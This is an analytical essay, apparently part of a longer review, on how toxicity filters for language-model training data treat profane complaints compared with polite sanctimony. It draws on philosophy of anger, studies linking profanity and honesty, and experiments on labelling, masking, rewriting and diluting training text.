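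On this view, angry text can contain moral information even without an argument, because people get angry on behalf of those they think matter. A corpus with little anger about a group's mistreatment could make that mistreatment look less important. But Cherry's examples of Lordean rage include Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King Jr., whose published speeches and essays would mostly pass a profanity filter. The argument is a better defence of text with the aim of Lordean rage than of profane text in general.

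Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) directly address classifiers for offensive language in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*. Their main example is the drag queens' mock insults, which Perspective scored as if they were sincere. They argue that these insults also build friendships, and compare them with the deliberate rudeness of the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who mocked social conventions.

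This shows that offensive wording can have a moral purpose, but not that angry complaints do. The drag queens are being affectionate, so a filter that removes their jokes loses evidence of loyalty and solidarity rather than of grievance. Díaz and colleagues also don't argue for protecting an exchange between two homophobes who enjoy trading slurs, even though both consent to it.

Their criticism of the toxicity definition is more relevant to sanctimony. They note that people used to subtle slights may stay in a discussion that offends them. A definition based on whether people leave will miss this harm. The slights people put up with may often be the polite ones.

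Telling these cases apart requires knowing who is speaking to whom, and the text of a web page often doesn't show this. In two studies, *Whose Words Hurt?* found that people's judgments of an offensive statement depended partly on whether the speaker belonged to the group in question.

### Payback and moral high ground

Martha Nussbaum is the best-known recent critic of anger. Thomason's review of Nussbaum's 2016 book *Anger and Forgiveness* describes two ways anger goes wrong. An angry person may want payback, as if hurting the offender would undo the damage, which Nussbaum considers magical thinking. Or the person may treat the injury as a loss of status and try to bring the offender down, which Nussbaum considers narcissistic. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, in which a person protests a wrong and turns at once to putting things right, without wanting the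 offender to suffer.

If most anger is of the first two kinds, filtering it out might make the corpus a better guide to what people value on reflection. Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition rather than revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain the betrayal caused, without wanting the friend to break a leg. *Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) goes further and argues that expecting victims to convert their anger into Transition-Anger is itself unjust, because it burdens them on top of the original wrong.

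But Nussbaum's criticism doesn't correspond well to what filters remove. "Pay us our fucking money" is a demand for owed wages, not revenge, so its content could qualify as Transition-Anger. The magazine article *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed* mentions malpractice and divorce lawsuits among Nussbaum's favourite examples of payback. Lawyers conduct those lawsuits in very civil prose, most of which a toxicity filter would keep.

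The criticism also applies to sanctimony. Prospect's review of *Anger and Forgiveness* reports that Nussbaum objects even to some forgiveness, because it can put the forgiver on the moral high ground. Polite sanctimony clearly uses a wrong to gain status. Someone who accepts Nussbaum's view therefore has a reason to remove vengeful anger from a corpus, but no reason to prefer the payroll manager's remarks about higher standards. According to *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, Nussbaum also concedes that oppressed people's anger is a sign that they recognise the wrong done to them.

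Another argument for filtering is that angry posts can be performances, since exaggerated outrage is a standard form of moral grandstanding. Anger may also make moral judgments worse. The philosopher Glen Pettigrove, whom Srinivasan quotes, cites psychological studies in which anger about one thing distorted judgments about others. He says that someone angry about work is more likely both to kick the cat and to believe the cat deserves it. Civil complaints may therefore be more accurate about who is to blame, and their writers can be just as sincere. The worker who writes "That is wrong, and it should pay us now" may be as upset as the one who swears.

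The most practical argument for filtering is that abusive text hurts the people it targets, and a model can learn to reproduce it. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing documents with high toxicity scores made models less toxic. Filtering has this benefit even if it also removes some justified complaints. Annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues weighed the same trade-off, and some chose to keep flagged sentences because the sentences contained first-person testimony.

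How much moral information a text carries may depend more on whether it contains a complaint than on whether it is angry. "The bastards kept three weeks of our wages" identifies a specific wrong, and so would a polite version of the same complaint. A statement that the speaker has always valued fairness doesn't explain what fairness requires of an employer. A corpus with fewer complaints and more statements of principle would therefore be less informative about what people object to, even if every sentence were sincere.

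### Whether people who swear are more honest

If swearing were a sign of candour, that would be another reason to keep profane text. *Frankly, we do give a damn* (Feldman, Lian and colleagues, 2016) reports a positive correlation between profanity and honesty in three studies.

| Sample | Measure of profanity | Measure of honesty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 people online | Swear words they listed, and how often they said they swore | Low scores on a "lie scale" | 0.13 to 0.34 |
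| 73,789 Facebook users | Share of swear words in their status updates | A formula based on word counts | 0.20 |
| 50 US states | Average profanity of Facebook users | An index of government integrity | 0.35 |

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.20 means that profanity accounts for about 4% of the variation in the honesty score. The study of states is weak evidence about individuals, because the people who swear and the officials who follow the rules could be different people.

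The formula in the Facebook study came from earlier experiments in which people lied or told the truth on request. It counts words such as "I" and "but" as signs of honesty, and verbs of motion and anxious words as signs of lying. The original version counted all negative emotion words as signs of lying, including angry ones. Of these, Feldman and colleagues kept only the anxious words, because swearing and anger overlap so much that including angry words would have biased the result. With the original version, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.02, so the result depends on whether anger counts as a sign of lying, which is close to the question at issue.

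The formula would also be a poor test of sanctimony. Three of the 20 words in the payroll manager's sentence about higher standards ("I", "myself" and "me") refer to the speaker. That is 15%, compared with an average of about 4% for the Facebook users, and under the formula the higher rate would count in the manager's favour.

The main dispute is over the lie scale, which includes questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Feldman and colleagues followed the traditional interpretation, in which people who claim to be that virtuous are probably lying. De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues argued in a 2018 critique, *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity*, that when nothing is at stake, people who claim to be virtuous tend to be telling the truth. People who scored higher on the same lie scale also got somewhat higher ratings for honesty and humility from people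 who knew them (a correlation of 0.19).

The critique also tested profanity more directly, using the questionnaire item "I never swear". Among 1,106 people, those whose acquaintances said they never swore rated themselves slightly higher on honesty and humility (0.24). In a separate experiment, 139 people tossed a coin twice in private and got €5 if they reported two successes, which had a 25% chance of happening. People who said they swore reported two successes more often than expected by chance. But the correlation was only −0.09, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.08, which is consistent with no relationship.

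In *What Is Honesty?*, Feldman replied that there are two kinds of honesty, being true to oneself and dealing fairly with others. Someone could cheat and freely admit it. Feldman also showed 262 people two sets of answers to the lie scale, one claiming perfect virtue and one admitting every fault. Of these people, 71% thought the person who admitted the faults was more honest. In *Still Misinterpreting Lie Scales* (2018), de Vries and colleagues answered that a perfect score is extremely rare (three of the 307 people Feldman's team originally recruited) and that ordinary people's opinions can't establish what a scale measures. They also cited a study in which a similar scale had almost no correlation with being true to oneself (0.05).

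De Vries and colleagues have the better argument about the lie scale, because ratings by acquaintances are stronger evidence than strangers' impressions of an unusual questionnaire. Their evidence that people who swear are less honest is weaker, because it relies on one question and small correlations. Swearing seems to be weak evidence of either honesty or dishonesty.

The dispute bears on sanctimony because the manager's claim to have "always held myself to a higher standard" sounds a lot like the answers that produce a high score on a lie scale. If de Vries and colleagues are right, many people who describe themselves this way in an anonymous survey really are fairly honest. But survey respondents are asked about their virtues, while the manager volunteered the claim to colleagues whose opinion matters.

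### Why neither side measured sincere complaints

Both sides compared people who swear more with people who swear less. For a training corpus, the relevant comparison is between complaints with swearing and complaints without it. A person who hardly ever swears might do so only when a wrong is serious, and that swearing would be informative even if people who swear a lot were less honest on average. Swearing from someone who swears at everything would convey almost nothing.

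The participants' reasons for swearing fit both possibilities. In the first study by Feldman and colleagues, people rated reasons for swearing on a scale from 0 to 5. Expressing negative emotions averaged 4.09, habit 3.08 and insulting others 1.41. The paper also cites earlier work in which innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to swear when denying an accusation. That work comes closer to testing a particular statement, but it concerns people who deny accusations rather than people who make them.

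A better study would use investigated complaints, such as claims for unpaid wages that a labour inspector upheld or rejected. Researchers could compare how often inspectors upheld profane and civil claims, controlling for the type of claim and the evidence. They would need to hide the wording from whoever judged the claims, since an inspector might trust polite people more. Even then, the study would measure whether complaints were correct rather than sincere, because a worker can honestly misread a payslip.

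## Alternatives to discarding angry text

A developer who wants the moral information in angry posts, but doesn't want a model that swears at its users, has several options besides deleting the posts. The table gives each option's likely effect on blunt anger and polite sanctimony. These are inferences from how the methods work, because none of the supporting experiments measured moral style.

| Option | Blunt anger | Polite sanctimony |
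|---|---|---|
| Label each sentence | Learned, but rare in default answers | Still common in default answers |
| Remove or mask only the offensive words or sentences | The complaint stays, without the insults | Unchanged |
| Filter less | Increases | Increases if quality filters were removing it |
| Rewrite angry text | Turns into calm, instructive text | Kept, and possibly increased |
| Add text from civil sources | Diluted | Depends on the source |
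| Filter sanctimony as well | Still removed | Falls, along with sincere moral argument |

### Labelling each sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models on toxic text but marked it as toxic. They split documents into sentences, scored each one for toxicity with Detoxify, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models trained on all the text, including the markers. To generate text, the researchers prompted the models with the "good" marker and blocked them from producing either marker themselves. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents, but labelling sentences worked much better.

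The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. Labelling cut the average toxicity of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering out toxic documents was the next best method, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while labelling made it slightly better. Labelling also worked fairly well against hostile prompts. After an automated search for prompts that would provoke abuse, the worst of them produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one.

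Labelling doesn't correct an imbalance between the registers, though. If the model learns the labels perfectly, its writing after the "good" marker has the same mix of registers as the sentences that got that marker. A sentence filter with the same threshold would have kept those same sentences. If 40% of blunt anger and 90% of polite sanctimony get the "good" marker, the ratio of sanctimony to anger in default answers rises 2.25-fold, as in the earlier filtering example. Because Detoxify penalizes swearing, "Pay us our fucking money" would almost certainly get the "bad" marker. The threshold was also very strict, at a toxicity score of about 0.0006, so a lot of mild text probably got the "bad" marker too.

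The advantage over filtering is that the model still learns from angry text and can write it when someone supplies the other marker. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a weakness, because anyone who can download the model could use the markers to bring out abuse. But the same ability is useful to someone who wants help with a furious letter to a landlord.

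Separate labels for hostile wording, complaint and self-praise would suit this problem better than "good" and "bad". A developer could then ask for complaint without self-praise, whether or not the wording is hostile. No known study has tried this.

Developers would probably have to plan such labels before training starts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a warning marker to harmful text starting at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through. Steering a model away from text associated with the marker worked best when the marker was used from the beginning. Their marker flagged dangerous content as well as rude language, so the result may not fully apply to tone.

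### Removing the insult and keeping the complaint

Dolma's filter deletes single sentences, but developers can filter even single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* applies this to medical knowledge, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not. The researchers then either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or used loss masking, which let the model read these tokens without learning to predict them.

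Token filtering removed medical knowledge with less loss of knowledge in related subjects, such as biology, than removing whole documents did. For the largest model, replacing the tokens set back medical learning as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents.

With placeholders, the blunt complaint about wages would become "The [blank] kept three weeks of our wages. Pay us our [blank] money." The grievance and the demand survive because "bastards" and "fucking" add hostility but no facts. In "You thieves, you forgot to pay us again", however, the insult is also the accusation, and removing "thieves" makes a charge of dishonesty look like a complaint about carelessness. The method therefore works only when a classifier can separate insults from the claims around them. The classifier must also distinguish "bastards"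 aimed at an employer from the same word in a novel or a history of royal succession.

Even then, the effect would probably be much weaker than it was for medicine. The researchers point out that filtering out toxic text leaves most of the same words in the training data, in harmless contexts, whereas filtering out medical text leaves little medical vocabulary. They expect their results to extend to character traits, but they tested only medicine.

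Wang and colleagues tested loss masking on toxic text. They replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of Olmo-1B's pretraining with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The model was given the full posts but was trained to predict only the sentences with very low toxicity scores. In a second version, training penalized the model for predicting the most toxic sentences.

Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same posts in the usual way, and wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the clean sentences from those posts didn't improve recognition, so the improvement depended on the toxic ones. The advantage remained after a short round of post-training on 150,000 examples. The penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, but masking didn't.

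A model trained this way could learn what usually follows an angry complaint, such as an explanation or a reply, without learning to write the complaint itself. That would help it understand a furious tenant, but it wouldn't make the model's own moral language any blunter. Masking might also keep the model from learning to write a good deal of ordinary speech, since about 70% of the masked text was only "possibly toxic", a category that covered scores from 0.0001 to 0.99.

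### Filtering less

The simplest alternative is to keep more of the web. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with five filtered versions, using models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They started with samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained the models on the same text many times, to imitate a future in which developers have plenty of computing power but have run out of new text.

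With the smallest sample, models of at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, but the 15-million-parameter model never did. Larger samples needed more repetition. A billion-parameter model had to read a 670-million-token sample about once, and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times, before unfiltered text overtook a standard filtered version. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest recent training runs. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited.

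The tests measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection written by a language model) and answered simple questions about science, everyday physics and social situations. They did not measure tone or toxicity. C4's word list had already removed pages with common swear words, so the tests contained little profane anger. None of the five filters was a toxicity classifier, and none of the models went through post-training.

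The study by Mohri and colleagues suggests that large models can train on a lot of poor text without getting worse at other kinds of text. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. They think a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text. If that also applies to registers, a model could learn from angry posts and still write calmly when the context calls for it. In the pretraining experiments with 4chan text, toxicity became easier to remove afterwards, which fits this idea.

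Developers could keep removing duplicates and spam and relax only the toxicity threshold, or use no toxicity classifier, as the Olmo 3 team did for web pages. Dropping every filter would bring back spam, bigotry and polite sanctimony along with angry complaints.

### Rewriting angry text as instruction

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast for schoolchildren or a conversation between parent and child. This produced over 100 billion tokens. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. The language model then turned those refusals into articles with a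 moral lesson.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. After that, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest and rewritten text | 33.6% |
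| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model easier to misuse, and Sam and colleagues also found that their models were least safe when pretrained only on safe text. Both results count against simply discarding harmful text. The moral lessons cut the attack success rate by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text, although Maini and colleagues say that the lessons brought the largest gain.

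This method is the most likely to add polite sanctimony. The scoring instructions give 4 points for strong profanity or aggressive insults, and 1 point for "damn" or "hell". One of their examples, a sentence that calls for overthrowing the government "because they are all corrupt and don't care about us", also gets 4. The worker's demand for "our fucking money" would probably get 4 too. It could then become a dialogue about abusive language, and finally an article on why respectful communication matters. The payroll manager's remarks about higher standards would get 0 and stay as they are.

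Unlike deletion, rewriting can create new moralizing text. In the earlier billion-word corpus, which has equal amounts of blunt anger and polite sanctimony, deleting 60% of the anger raises the ratio of sanctimony to anger from 1 to 2.5. If a model instead rewrites that 60% as moral lessons of the same length, and a quarter of them are sanctimonious, the ratio rises to about 2.9 and the amount of sanctimony grows by 15%.

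The quarter is a guess, and the real share could be close to zero. The instructions call for lessons in the third person, which leaves little room for self-praise, and for refusals that don't judge the person asking. Maini and colleagues checked whether their models refused harmless requests too often and found no sign of it, but they didn't check whether the models had become preachier.

Rewriting can also make the facts vaguer. One original page, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, states plainly that the victims were Black. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The parent does bring up racism, but the part of the conversation printed in the paper never identifies the victims. A safer instruction for angry complaints would be to change the insults and keep every detail of who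 did what to whom, which would make the complaint civil without adding a lesson.

### Adding text from civil sources

Developers can also dilute toxic text with text from polite sources. For *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy collected 159 billion tokens of company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They further trained two small pretrained models on a billion tokens of these filings. The share of toxic continuations fell by 33% for Pythia-1.4B and by 18% for Phi-1.5.

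These figures count continuations that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective. Phi-1.5's average score hardly changed (from 0.090 to 0.089), so the filings made its worst outputs rarer but left its usual tone about the same. Wang and Levy compared the models only with their original versions, so training on a billion tokens of text about cookery or chemistry instead might have reduced toxicity just as much.

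Business filings are an odd source of moral speech, since most of the text concerns finances, risks and contracts. Adding them to the training data would make both blunt anger and polite sanctimony a smaller share of it. But companies also use filings to present themselves well, and Wang and Levy warn that the text can be legal and still subtly misleading. They add that a model trained only on filings might lack imagination.

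In this corpus, a company might disclose that former employees have filed wage claims that it considers without merit, then affirm its commitment to integrity elsewhere in the same report. The workers' own account would usually be missing. Letters to the editor and court reports are also fairly civil, but they contain many more complaints from people who believe someone has wronged them.

### Filtering out sanctimony as well

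If toxicity filters favour polite sanctimony, a developer could try to correct the imbalance with a sanctimony filter. People would label sample passages, a classifier would learn from the labels, and the developer would delete whatever scored above a threshold. If the toxicity filter had kept 40% of the anger and 90% of the sanctimony, the new filter would have to remove about 56% of the remaining sanctimony to restore the original ratio of anger to sanctimony.

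Labeling would be the first problem, since even trained annotators disagree about whether a passage moralizes, and sanctimony is harder to judge. A classifier's false positives would then be mainly sincere moral argument, which uses the same vocabulary. Suppose the billion-word corpus has 20 million words of polite sanctimony and 60 million words of sincere, civil moral argument. Suppose also that a classifier catches 80% of the sanctimony but flags 20% of the sincere argument and 1% of everything else.

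| | Words in corpus | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Polite sanctimony | 20 million | 16 million |
| Sincere moral argument | 60 million | 12 million |
| Everything else | 920 million | 9.2 million |

Only 43% of what this filter removes is sanctimonious. It would also remove some civil complaints, and the toxicity filter has already removed many angry ones, so the corpus would contain fewer complaints of both kinds.

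In the medical experiment, adding even a few errors to the labels made filtering much less effective. The researchers could compensate by removing far more text and training larger models, which learned what they needed from the remaining text. That is reasonable when the extra text removed is general biology. With a sanctimony filter, much of it would be people explaining what they think is right. Preachers and activists might have the most text removed, because they moralize often and openly.

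Labelling sanctimonious passages would do less damage than deleting them, because a mislabelled passage stays in the corpus. Developers could also record the share of annotators who found a passage sanctimonious, instead of a yes or no, and have the model write by default like the passages that hardly any annotators found sanctimonious. The model's default answers would still leave out sincere moral arguments that many annotators had found sanctimonious.
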